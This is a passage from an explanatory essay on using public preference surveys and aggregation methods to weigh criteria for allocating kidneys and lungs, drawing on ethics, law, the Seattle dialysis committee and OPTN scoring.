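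Someone judging between two kidney patients could face a milder version of this. To understand everything at stake, she might need to know what it is like to spend five years on dialysis at 65 and what it is like to face death at 35, but having either experience could change how she saw the other.

One reply is that a survey does not need full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments do not apply to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Fumagalli likewise defends informed preferences while rejecting fully idealised ones, and lets the amount of information required vary with the choice. A second reply, from the essay by crazy88, is that a definition of what is good must be right in every case, but a method of finding out may be useful even if it sometimes fails. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post reviewing the debate, similarly suggests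 that Sobel's argument loses its force if the method is allowed to make mistakes.

These replies work well for simple corrections, since a respondent can learn how many 65-year-olds survive a transplant without becoming a different person. A smaller problem remains, because different ways of informing her may lead to different choices. *A Systematic Review of Elicitation Methods for Distributional Preferences in Healthcare* found that small changes in wording, such as describing a gain as years of life or as better quality of life, substantially changed people's answers.

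Researchers could measure how serious this is by giving two groups the same facts in a different order, starting one group with survival figures and the other with patients' accounts of dialysis. If 62% of the first group and 47% of the second chose the younger patient, there would be no single answer to what informed people would choose in this case. The model should then report a range of support for the younger patient. If that range includes 50%, either patient could have majority support, and a hospital could use a lottery or another principle to decide.

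Rosati also argues that a person may not care what her fully informed self would want. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate and so has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. *On the limits of idealized values* makes the related point that a person's hypothetical selves cannot tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. If respondents understood how a model had corrected their choices and still rejected the result, researchers would find it hard to claim to be applying the respondents' own standards.

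### Preferences that should carry no weight

A respondent might know every relevant fact, reason perfectly and still want patients from an ethnic group she hates to go last. If she endorses her hatred, holding her to her own standards will not remove it.

In an essay in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist John Harsanyi argued that social decisions should respect people's informed preferences but leave out "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He reasoned that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards others, so it need not take account of the part of someone's personality that wishes others harm.

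Fumagalli notes that some philosophers resist such exclusions because what is good for a person is separate from what is moral, so satisfying a spiteful wish might still benefit the spiteful person. But hospitals do not allocate kidneys to benefit survey respondents, so this objection gives no reason to count malice here. Harsanyi's proposal is harder to apply when malice is hard to distinguish from a moral view. For example, two people may give past drinking the same weight, one out of contempt for drinkers and the other because she thinks people should bear the consequences of risks they chose.

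In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a broader distinction between personal preferences, which are about what someone wants for herself, and external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In one of his examples, some people want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient even though a black patient needs it more. If a government counts their preferences, the black patient may go without it because others think less of him. Dworkin thought counting kindly external preferences was a problem too. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' interests count twice.

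Taken literally, this objection would rule out almost everything in a kidney survey, because respondents are nearly always choosing for strangers. The best reply comes from Rogowski and John, who suggest treating answers as judgements about which rule would be fair, rather than as desires for a government to satisfy. For example, someone without children might think that treatment for children with severe hereditary diseases should come before the free yoga classes she would enjoy. Her answer counts as an opinion about a rule, which others can ask her to defend, and her pleasure at the result isn't added to a total. Respondents can defend the view that people who have waited longest have a fair claim, but not the view that some people matter less.

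In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguished two ways to filter out objectionable preferences. A society can remove them before adding everyone's preferences together, or it can limit the decisions that can follow from the total. Setting the weight of race to zero in a fitted model is a filter of the first kind, and a law against racial discrimination is one of the second. The law has the advantage that nobody needs to work out why respondents chose as they did.

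### The Seattle dialysis committee

Lay people have made such decisions about real patients. In the early 1960s, Seattle had one of the first centres offering long-term dialysis, with far fewer places than patients. Doctors screened out people they considered medically unsuitable, including those over 45. An anonymous committee then chose among the rest. Its seven members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a labour leader, a state official and a surgeon.

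The committee had no fixed criteria. Members considered candidates' income, net worth, education, occupation, dependents, past achievements and future potential. Shana Alexander described their discussions in *Life* magazine in 1962. In her account, the surgeon was impressed that one candidate was active in church work, which he took as a sign of character, and the labour leader thought the committee should consider how easily each man's widow could remarry.

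David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier responded in a 1968 law review article that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys, meaning that the committee favoured people who lived as its members did. Congress largely ended the rationing of dialysis in 1972 by extending Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with kidney failure. Unlike the shortage of dialysis machines, the shortage of donated kidneys cannot be ended by spending more money.

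The committee's decisions are evidence that well-meaning people with detailed information about patients may end up judging their social worth. The information may even have encouraged this, because members could not have rewarded church work without knowing about it. Giving respondents more information may therefore not always make their choices fairer.

The committee's decisions are weaker evidence about surveys, because its seven members deliberated in secret, were not a sample of the public, and did not have to apply the same weights from one meeting to the next. A survey can include thousands of people, leave out church attendance and publish the weight given to every other feature. But a large sample does not remove values that most people share. Respondents in the ventilator experiment favoured volunteers, for example, so a rule based on their choices would reward good citizenship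 as the committee did, only more consistently.

### What the law excludes

Some features are off limits however much weight the public gives them. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include transplant hospitals. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act does the same for disability.

In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule explaining how Section 504 applies to medical treatment. The rule bars hospitals from denying or limiting treatment because they believe a disabled person's life has less value or that the person will burden others. It also restricts measures that discount the value of extending life because of a disability. Hospitals may still refuse treatment for legitimate medical reasons.

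This could affect the large weight that the German public gave to quality of life after a transplant. A low expected quality of life may be a legitimate reason to choose someone else if the cause is that the transplant is likely to go badly. But the same weight would also penalise patients for a disability, such as paralysis, that has nothing to do with the kidney. A model that combined both causes in a single quality-of-life score could break the law even if no respondent had been asked about disability.

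Section 504 can also cover alcoholism and a history of it, so a patient could challenge a penalty for past alcoholism if it had no bearing on the transplant's success. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 restricts the use of age in federally funded programmes, but its exceptions include uses that a programme needs to operate normally or meet its legal objectives. The national kidney system already uses age to estimate survival.

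Laws can be unjust, so a legal limit doesn't prove that a feature is morally irrelevant. But the limit gives patients a claim that doesn't depend on their popularity, which is what Dworkin thought rights were for. Rogowski and John similarly observe that if a German public insurer's decision about funding a treatment went to court, judges would ask whether the insurer had followed legitimate principles and procedures, not whether its decision had satisfied the most preferences.

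### Ethical principles and public opinion

In a 2009 article in *The Lancet*, Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel compared the main principles for allocating scarce care and proposed a combination they called the complete lives system. Persad's later chapter summarises the system and defends it against critics. The table compares the system with the survey results described earlier.

| Principle | Complete lives system | What the public favours |
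|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives or years of life | Includes both | Usually favours patients who are more likely to survive or would gain more years |
| Put the youngest first | Includes a version that gives children and adolescents the highest priority | Favours the young in most experiments |
| Put the sickest first | Excludes it | Gives weight to urgency, alongside benefit |
| First come, first served | Excludes it | Gives weight to waiting time in most experiments; it was the Australian public's top principle |
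| Hold a lottery | Allows it as a way of treating people equally | Uses it for some close cases when a survey offers a coin toss |
| Reward usefulness or past conduct | Only for front-line medical workers | Gives some weight to dependents, blame and social contribution |
| Use race, religion or wealth | Excludes them | Mostly says they should not count |

The biggest disagreement is about waiting and urgency. Persad objects that first come, first served is unfair to people who do not have time to queue or who die before their turn. US kidney policy partly addresses this objection by counting waiting time from when a patient's kidneys failed, not only from when the patient joined the list. Patients who die while waiting still get no benefit from the years they waited.

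He objects to putting the sickest first because it considers only the present. He argues that a 24-year-old who will die in a year without treatment is worse off than a 74-year-old who will die tomorrow, because the older patient has already had 50 more years of life. He adds that treating the sickest first comes close to a factual mistake if people assume everyone else will get treatment later.

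Corrected preferences could help because researchers can test whether people make that assumption. They could tell some respondents how many patients are still waiting or have died three years after joining the list, and see whether support for putting the sickest first falls. If it does, the public's disagreement with Persad was partly about facts. If it doesn't, people may care more than he does about who is in danger now.

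Part of the disagreement may also come from the surveys. Persad criticises one that defined the sickest patients as those who need an organ "most urgently", since respondents may have favoured these patients because of their need rather than how sick they were. *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off* found another source of error in earlier surveys, which assumed that everyone rated health conditions the same way. When researchers used each person's own ratings, people still favoured the worst off, but less strongly than previous work had suggested.

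The complete lives system is not a settled standard for judging the public's preferences. Some of its critics defend first come, first served, and others think the sickest are the worst off. Persad accepts that several modified versions would be reasonable, including ones that change how much priority very young children receive, but he would not accept a system that gave the young no priority.

### Setting principles, breaking ties or weighing

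Public preferences could have three roles in an allocation rule. The most ambitious is deciding which principles the rule follows. All four objections apply fully to this role, because nothing outside the survey would stop a popular prejudice from becoming a principle. Surveys can still suggest principles that experts have missed, but someone then has to argue for them.

The most modest use of public preferences is to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues did in their simulated kidney exchange. This loses no transplants, but it can greatly affect particular patients. If drinking decides every tie, a heavy drinker loses all of them, even if respondents gave drinking little weight. A lottery would give each tied patient an equal chance. Anyone who prefers the survey to a lottery therefore has to show that drinking is a good enough reason to choose one patient over another, and a majority of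 forced choices is not enough to show that.

Public judgement has its best claim when it is used to weigh principles that people have already accepted on other grounds. Ethical argument may establish that both years of life and waiting time should count, but it rarely establishes how much waiting time a year of life should count for. Suppose an ethics committee decides that one more year of life could reasonably count for anything from three months to a year of waiting. A 35-year-old would gain ten more years of life from a kidney than a 65-year-old who has waited three years longer. At three months per year of life, the younger patient's advantage is worth 2.5 years of waiting, so the older patient gets the kidney. At six months, it is worth five years, so the younger patient gets it.

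The committee has to choose a number, and an informed public's number has a better claim to be used than one the committee picks privately. Public preferences would still be subject to limits. If the survey produced a rate of three years of waiting per year of life, which is above the committee's original range, the committee would have to use a lower figure or explain why that range was wrong. Past drinking would get no weight unless someone had first argued successfully for including it.

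Rogowski and John propose a procedure along these lines for deciding which treatments public insurers should cover. A group of patients, doctors, officials and experts first discusses the criteria, agrees on weights, and decides how close the public's weights should be to its own. One possible standard is that the group's weights should match those of two-thirds of the population. Researchers then survey the population. If the weights aren't close enough, the group has to justify its decision, though the survey isn't taken to reveal the "true" weights.

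Rogowski and John base this on the idea that a rule is fair if the people living under it could agree to it. People who don't know which illness they will get may all accept a rule that produces the most health, since it improves everyone's prospects. Disabled people have no such reason to accept a rule that always puts them lower. But Rogowski and John acknowledge that agreement can be unfair, because people in a weak position may accept a bad rule when the alternative is worse. For example, a patient with no other chance of a kidney might agree to almost any terms.

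## How can people who disagree be combined into one rule?

People who know the same facts will still disagree about how to weigh time spent waiting against years of life, but a national waiting list needs one rule. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get one. Researchers can pool everyone's answers and fit a single model. They can fit a model to each person and combine the weights, usually by averaging them. Or they can fit a model to each person and count each model's choice as a vote in each decision.

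### Pooling, averaging and voting

Freedman and colleagues pooled all the answers in their kidney exchange study into one set of scores. Pooling works even when each person answers only a few questions, and it predicts choices almost as well as fitting a separate model for each person. Sheraz and colleagues compared the two on the Duke group's repeated surveys, using three fitting methods on two datasets. Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points in all six comparisons, and the pooled model did better in one. But most pairs of patients are easy to choose between, so this is weak evidence that people agree about the hard ones.

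In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) combined averaging with voting. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had chosen whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. They estimated each person's weights from about 14 choices, then averaged the weights across people. They also proved that if one model of this kind represents everyone's preferences, most common voting rules pick the option with the highest total, so nobody needs to run the vote. They wanted this shortcut because a car has a split second to decide. A computer ranking kidney patients has more time and could easily poll a few thousand separate models instead.

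A test of this shortcut compared the averaged model with a Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. The averaged model picked the vote's winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Even when the two methods agreed, both could have been ignoring the same minority.

Averaging can also unintentionally give consistent respondents more influence, because careless answers shrink a person's weights. Suppose one respondent thinks a year of life is worth two years of waiting and another thinks it is worth half a year of waiting. If both answer consistently, the first might have weights of 0.4 for life and 0.2 for waiting, and the second 0.2 and 0.4. Both weights then average 0.3, so a year of life counts as much as a year of waiting. If the second answers carelessly and their weights shrink to 0.05 and 0.1,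 the averages become 0.225 and 0.15, and a year of life counts as much as a year and a half of waiting. Baharav and colleagues avoid this by first scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

### Voting on the trade-offs

People could instead vote on the trade-offs themselves. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, 2015) considers asking each voter how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as a gallon of gasoline, and taking the median. An extreme answer can shift an average a lot but barely moves a median, so voters have no reason to exaggerate.

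With three things to compare, however, the medians can contradict one another. This table adapts their example to kidneys:

| | Value of one dependent in years of life | Value of one year of life in months of waiting | Value of one dependent in months of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Second respondent | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Third respondent | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 6 |

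Each respondent is consistent, but the first two medians imply that a dependent is worth 2 × 4 = 8 months of waiting, while the third median is 6 months. Suppose one patient has a dependent and an otherwise identical patient has waited seven months longer. The hospital would choose the patient with the dependent if it used the first two medians, and the other patient if it used the third.

Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, propose choosing the consistent set of trade-offs closest to everyone's answers. They measure distance in logarithms, so doubling a value counts as much as halving it, and switching from months to years makes no difference. In the kidney example this leaves a tie. The hospital could raise the value of a dependent to eight months, or keep it at six and lower one of the other values.

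Researchers can also change the combined rule by dividing up the features differently, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose three people consider past drinking both as a risk to the new kidney and as a matter of responsibility. The first would subtract two years of waiting for risk and one for responsibility. The second would subtract one for risk and two for responsibility, and the third would subtract one for each. The median is one year for each part, so the total penalty is two years. But if researchers ask about drinking as a whole, the answers are three, three and two years, and the median penalty is three years.

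### Three groups and three patients

Suppose one kidney is compatible with three patients. Patient U is the most urgent, patient W has waited longest, and patient B would benefit most. Three groups of 100 people rank them as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | W | B |
| 2 | W | B | U |
| 3 | B | U | W |

Two-thirds of respondents prefer patient U to patient W, two-thirds prefer W to B, and two-thirds prefer B to U. This cycle of majority preferences is called Condorcet's paradox. Each patient wins 200 of 300 comparisons against one rival and 100 of 300 against the other.

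A pooled Bradley–Terry model matches each patient's total number of wins, which is 300 out of 600 for all three. It therefore gives them equal scores and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although the actual split is 67 to 33. The scores would be the same if all 300 people had tossed coins. A committee that saw only the scores might conclude that people had no preference about who got the kidney. Comparing the predicted percentages with the actual ones would reveal the mistake.

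There is also no winner if each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, because the patients tie whether researchers average the points or add them up as votes. Voting on one pair at a time does produce a winner, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If U faces W first, U wins and then loses to B. If W faces B first, W wins and then loses to U.

A small change in the groups' sizes can also break the tie. With 34 people in the first group and 33 in each of the others, the Borda totals are 101 for U, 100 for W and 99 for B. Patient U gets the kidney, although 66 of the 100 people would rather give it to B. A lottery would be easier to defend here, because each patient would lose a majority vote to one of the others.

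### Drawing from the range of opinion

A model can also represent how much people differ. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with a few models instead of one, though this would require a new way of combining the models. Freedman, the lead author of the earlier kidney exchange study, reanalysed its 289 respondents' choices between eight patients in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020). The paper uses a continuous range of weights instead of a few types of respondent.

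The method comes from economists' work on demand for cars. It assumes that each respondent has their own weights for age, drinking and cancer, and that these weights follow bell curves across the population. Freedman used each respondent's full set of answers to estimate the average of each weight, how widely it varies, and how the weights vary together.

The bell curve is an assumption, and it can imply opinions that nobody holds. If the weight in favour of light drinkers averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the curve would lie below zero. The model would then imply that about one person in six wanted heavy drinkers to come first, even if no respondent did.

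When a patient–donor pair joins the exchange, the new matching algorithm gives it a set of weights drawn at random from these curves of public opinion, regardless of the donor's own views. The algorithm uses those weights to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. It then finds the swaps with the highest total score, without reducing the number of transplants.

Freedman simulated five years of daily matching 50 times for each of three algorithms. She scored each transplant by how the drawn weights ranked the recipient's type, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median result was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with the earlier study's single set of weights, and 4.06 with equal weights for everyone. All three matched about 62% of patients.

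The new algorithm had an advantage in this test because it chose recipients using the same drawn weights that determined its score, so its effect on patients is more informative. With the single set of weights, healthy young light drinkers almost always received a kidney. Drawn weights still favoured them, but gave less popular types of patient a better chance.

For a patient, this works like a lottery with odds set by public opinion. For example, drawing one of the three groups at random would give U, W and B a one-in-three chance each. But a random draw will sometimes pick an unusual view. If 5% of respondents held a prejudice that the researchers had failed to remove, it would influence about 5% of the draws.

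### How a majority can decide every case

A single national rule decides thousands of cases, so the same people can lose repeatedly. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that if 51% of voters always agree, ordinary voting gives them 100% of the decisions.

Averaging also favours the majority, though less strongly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each with a single set of weights. They treat a set of weights as an arrow whose direction shows how much each feature counts relative to the others. The angle between the two groups' arrows shows how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all pairs of patients, provided that differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction.

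Suppose 70% of people care only about years of life and 30% only about waiting, which puts their arrows 90 degrees apart. The averaged weights are 0.7 for life and 0.3 for waiting. When the groups disagree about two patients, the minority wins only if the gap in waiting is more than 2.3 times the gap in years of life, in comparable units. Feffer and colleagues' formula gives these results for a 30% minority:

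| Angle between the groups' weights | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° (opposite views) | 0% |

The minority falls further below its 30% share as the disagreement grows. If the groups voted on each case instead, the minority would lose every dispute, whatever the angle.

Training one model on everyone's pooled answers can have much the same effect as voting. Chandak and colleagues fitted a separate model to the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and generated 100 decisions likely to divide them. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country made the same choice as a simple vote 84% of the time, so equal amounts of data did not give each country a proportional influence.

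People can make the imbalance worse by answering strategically. In the example, the majority could pretend that a long wait should count against a patient, giving weights of 0.90 for life and −0.43 for waiting. The average weight for waiting would then be 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 = 0, and the minority would lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues proved that this happens whenever neither group can gain by changing only its own answers. Paid respondents in a one-off survey have little reason to answer strategically and don't know the average they would need to shift. Organised groups might do so if a survey would set real priorities.

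### Remedies and what they cost

Taking the median of each weight discourages exaggeration, but in Feffer and colleagues' two-group example the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one randomly chosen respondent gives each group a chance of setting the rule in proportion to its size and no reason to lie, but a single unusual respondent could set the rule for the whole country. Freedman's repeated draws reduce that risk across the system, though not for the patient affected by an unusual draw.

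Chandak and colleagues suggest letting groups of voters decide in proportion to their size over a series of decisions. One of their voting rules works as if every voter had the same budget to spend on decisions they support. Voters who have often got their way have less left for the next decision, so if 30% of voters agree with each other, they should get their way in at least three decisions out of ten. In the Moral Machine experiment, rules of this kind spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries than ordinary voting did. But they also reward some dishonesty, because a group can save its budget by hiding its support for an option that would win anyway.

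A more serious problem for organ allocation is that these rules are fair to respondents but not necessarily to the patients who need the kidneys. Suppose respondents who care about waiting have lost several decisions in a row, so the rule gives the next kidney to W. A week earlier it would have given the kidney to B, although neither patient's claim has changed. B could reasonably object that other people's losses in earlier decisions are no reason to deny B a kidney.

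Baharav and colleagues looked for a fixed set of weights that would treat patients consistently and still give minorities a fair share. They proposed the angular mean, the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's weights. In the 70–30 example, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's direction to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of disputes. Waiting then counts 51% as much as years of life, compared with 43% under ordinary averaging. They proved that, under the same assumption about differences between patients, each group agrees with the rule on a share of all pairs at least as large as the group's share of people.

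For an individual, that guarantee is very weak. Baharav and colleagues tested several methods on kidney data from 404 people, so each person's fair share was agreement with the rule on 1 in 404 pairs, or about 0.25%. With all eight patient features, people's weights were similar enough that the choice of method hardly mattered, and even the worst-served person agreed with the rule on about a third of pairs. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-served person got 0.3 of a fair share from averaging and 3.3 fair shares from the angular mean. Even the higher figure means agreeing with the rule on fewer than one pair in a hundred.

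A method from *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) did much better, raising the worst-served person's agreement to about 19%. It ranks a batch of patients by choosing the Borda winner first, then reducing the influence of the voters who contributed most to that patient's score, and repeating. However, it has no fixed weights to publish, and a patient's place can depend on who else is in the batch. It also helps minorities mainly further down the ranking, which makes no difference if there is only one kidney and the first patient accepts it.

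### Who should be asked?

Proportional methods give each view influence according to how many respondents hold it, so the result still depends on who responds. Freedman says the people recruited online for the kidney study are certainly not representative of society, and expects the wider population to disagree at least as much. The similarity among the 404 people in the later data may therefore partly reflect who signs up for online surveys.

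Researchers can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this works badly when a sample contains very few of them. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 2% of a sample of 289, about six people represent the whole group. Online surveys have another weakness if they are used to set real priorities. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman warn that one person may take part under several names, which can distort even a median.

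Even a perfectly representative sample would leave a minority outvoted. One alternative is to choose respondents who have a stake in the decision. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees acted as voters. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work well, but someone had to decide how many places each group would get.

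How much weight each group's views get could determine who receives a kidney. In the UK survey by Clark and colleagues, patients valued being 30 years younger as much as about 4.8 years of waiting, while professionals valued it as much as 14.4 years. Suppose a 65-year-old has waited eight years longer than an otherwise identical 35-year-old. If a hospital uses a weighted average of the two figures, the 65-year-old gets the kidney only if the surveyed patients' figure has more than two-thirds of the weight.

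Freedman suggests that future studies might give extra weight to doctors, policy-makers and people in kidney exchanges. The case for doctors is weaker than the case for patients, since doctors can contribute their knowledge without extra votes. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman consider a strict division in which experts explain the facts and voters decide the trade-offs. Patients could also inform other voters about life on dialysis, but they have a further claim to extra weight because they bear the consequences, while a healthy respondent loses nothing by saying that waiting should count for less.

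Patients have different interests, so giving more weight to waiting time helps some and hurts others. A survey of the waiting list also misses people who never managed to join it. Members of the public may need a transplant later, but many don't know which rule would benefit them, so they are less likely to answer out of self-interest.

Extra votes are also a poor way to protect a very small group. If patients who are hard to match made up 1% of respondents, counting each of their votes ten times would give them only about 9% of the total. It would also give them extra influence over questions in which they have no special stake, such as how much a patient's drinking or dependents should count. Guaranteeing them some priority, as the US system already does, protects them whatever the majority thinks.

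## What happens when the weights enter an organ allocation system?

The same weight can affect the outcome of many cases in one allocation system and hardly any in another. Its effect depends on which patients compete for the same organ, what other factors the rule includes, and whether hospitals follow the ranking. Freedman and colleagues used their survey's scores only to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, while the US lung system ranks every candidate by a weighted total.

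### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

The kidney exchange algorithm first counts every transplant equally and finds the largest number of patients it can match. Then, among the plans that match that many patients, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues estimated these scores from choices between eight kinds of patient.

In the earlier example with three patient–donor pairs, the type A patient can swap with only one of the two type B patients. Suppose one is a 30-year-old light drinker who has had skin cancer, with a score of 0.236, and the other is a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily, with a score of 0.103. The type A patient gets a kidney either way and adds the same amount to each swap's total score, so the algorithm picks the light drinker. Without scores, the choice would depend on how the software happened to search.

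Another example from Freedman and colleagues shows why the first step matters. Three pairs can complete a three-way swap, or one of them can swap with a fourth pair instead. One patient gets a transplant either way, so the choice is between the other two patients in the three-way swap and the fourth pair's patient. Suppose the two are 70-year-old heavy drinkers who have had cancer, with scores that add up to 0.006, and the fourth pair's patient is a healthy young light drinker with a score of 1. An algorithm that maximised the total score would help the young patient and turn away the other two. The survey results don't support that choice, because respondents never chose between one patient and two. The two-step algorithm avoids it by always making the larger swap.

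Freedman and colleagues compared their algorithm with a standard one that breaks ties arbitrarily, running each 20 times over five simulated years of daily matching. They cancelled half of the planned transplants at random, because many real matches fail when a late test finds an incompatibility or a surgeon rejects the kidney. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. The totals could have differed, because the pairs an algorithm matches on one day affect who is left to match later.

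The standard algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient. The new one matched healthy 30-year-old light drinkers nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers who had had cancer. Nearly all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Both algorithms matched the other pairs at about the same high rate, whatever the patient's score.

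A weight can therefore have effects that respondents never considered. A heavy drinker in an easily matched pair would lose almost nothing, while an equally heavy drinker with type O blood could miss out on a kidney. Nobody in the survey said that drinking should count more for people with type O blood, and it is hard to think of a reason it should. Freedman and colleagues expect that more carefully chosen weights would also mainly affect hard-to-match pairs, and they take no position on whether this counts for or against using them.

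They also tested how much the size of the scores matters by keeping the eight kinds of patient in the same order but spacing the scores evenly, from 1 for the most popular to 0.993 for the least. The results hardly changed. When two plans differ by only one patient, the algorithm's choice depends only on which patient ranks higher. Size can matter when plans differ by several patients. Suppose one plan helps the most and least popular kinds of patient, and another helps the second and third most popular. The first plan has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced scores, 1.997 to 1.993. Choices like this were apparently too rare to affect the results much.

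Freedman and colleagues still describe the project as a proof of concept. They advise against using their scores in a real exchange because the survey was very simple and they had not consulted medical experts or others with a stake in the result. However, the simulations show that the remaining obstacles are not technical.

### How a points total ranks lung patients

The size of each weight matters much more in a points system. Until 2023, the US lung system sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as a circle drawn around the donor's hospital. A candidate whose hospital was just inside the circle could come ahead of a sicker one whose hospital was just outside. The OPTN replaced the classes with a composite allocation score, a points total that combines all of a candidate's listed features. It calls this approach continuous distribution.

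The system gives each candidate a rating between 0 and 1 on every feature, multiplies each rating by the feature's weight, and adds up the results. The weights total 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the original weights and the revised ones that replaced them.

| Feature that earns points | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected survival over a year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
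| Higher expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having been a living donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

Suppose two adults are alike except that one is sicker and the other is closer to the donor. The sicker patient's urgency rating is 0.3 higher, and the closer patient's distance rating is 0.6 higher. Under the original weights, the sicker patient gains 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points and the closer one gains 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the sicker patient gets the lungs. Under the revised weights, the gains are 7.1 and 9 points, and the closer patient gets them. (The revision also changed how the system turns distance into a rating, which this example ignores.)

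The score includes several features that the public usually favours, including urgency, survival and youth, although only patients under 18 earn points for youth. It gives no points for time spent waiting, which the Australian public ranked first for kidneys, and none for dependents or past smoking.

### Asking people to compare features

In the summer of 2020, the OPTN consulted people about the lung weights through an online exercise open to anyone. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compared two features at a time, such as medical urgency and survival after a transplant, rather than choosing between patients. They said which feature should have more influence on who gets the lungs, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

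The method turns these answers into weights. Suppose a participant says that urgency is twice as important as survival, survival is three times as important as distance, and urgency is six times as important as distance. Her answers are consistent and give weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If she says instead that urgency is only four times as important as distance, no set of weights can match all three answers. The standard calculation then gives a compromise of 56%, 32% and 12%.

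This is quicker than a choice experiment, but it requires a judgement that many people find difficult. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys could usually say which features counted more, but not by how much. The comparison is also vague because it leaves out how far the patients differ on each feature. Someone who considers urgency more important in general might still care less about a small gap in urgency than a large gap in survival.

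In the exercise, survival after a transplant meant survival for one year, and participants' comments suggest that this definition affected the results. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020), the official report on the exercise, includes comments from one person who would have answered differently about longer-term outcomes and another who thought one year was too short. At a meeting of the lung committee, summarised by OPTN (2020), an attendee suspected that other participants had been thinking of longer survival too.

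Alcorn counts 196 participants, who spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% and patients 31%. Only 5%, or about ten people, described themselves as members of the general public or "other". Many of the patients lived around Washington, DC, where a committee member had encouraged them to take part. Alcorn reminds the committee that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey", and UNOS staff told members that informed participation mattered more than a large sample.

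The OPTN also wanted to know what weights its existing rules implied. A research firm, RTI International, estimated them by fitting a points system to the rankings those rules had produced, a method called revealed preference analysis. UNOS says the data came from thousands of rankings. The method resembles fitting a model to a respondent's choices, except that the rankings came from a policy rather than a person.

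| Feature | Old rules | Lung committee | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| Age (priority for children) | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Being hard to match | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Having been a living donor | – | 9% | 11% |
| Distance and ease of placement | 81% | 9% | 10% |

The committee's column adds up to only 91%, so at least one figure must be wrong. The most likely error is the 10% for being hard to match. Changing it to 19% would bring the total to 100% and fit Alcorn's ranking of the feature as third.

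The 81% for distance is also misleading because, as in the kidney surveys, a weight depends on the range of values being compared. The 81% comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a feasible transplant. Alcorn says that with more realistic distances, distance still counted for more than any other feature, but for far less than 81%.

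The participants' column gives equal weight to six groups, whatever their size, so about eight laboratory professionals had as much influence as about 60 patients. The organisations that recover organs from donors supplied 9% of the participants but had a sixth of the influence. Their staff were the only group to rank former living donors first. According to the OPTN minutes, this may reflect their experience with kidneys, where former donors already have priority.

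### From the exercise to the policy

Before deciding which weights to test, the committee compared the participants' weights with its own and with the old rules, read the comments, and discussed where they differed. UNOS staff sometimes asked members to defend the opposite view. Members could also enter different weights into an online tool and see how candidates moved up or down the ranking. The committee then repeated the exercise and chose several sets of weights for the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, the national research registry, to simulate.

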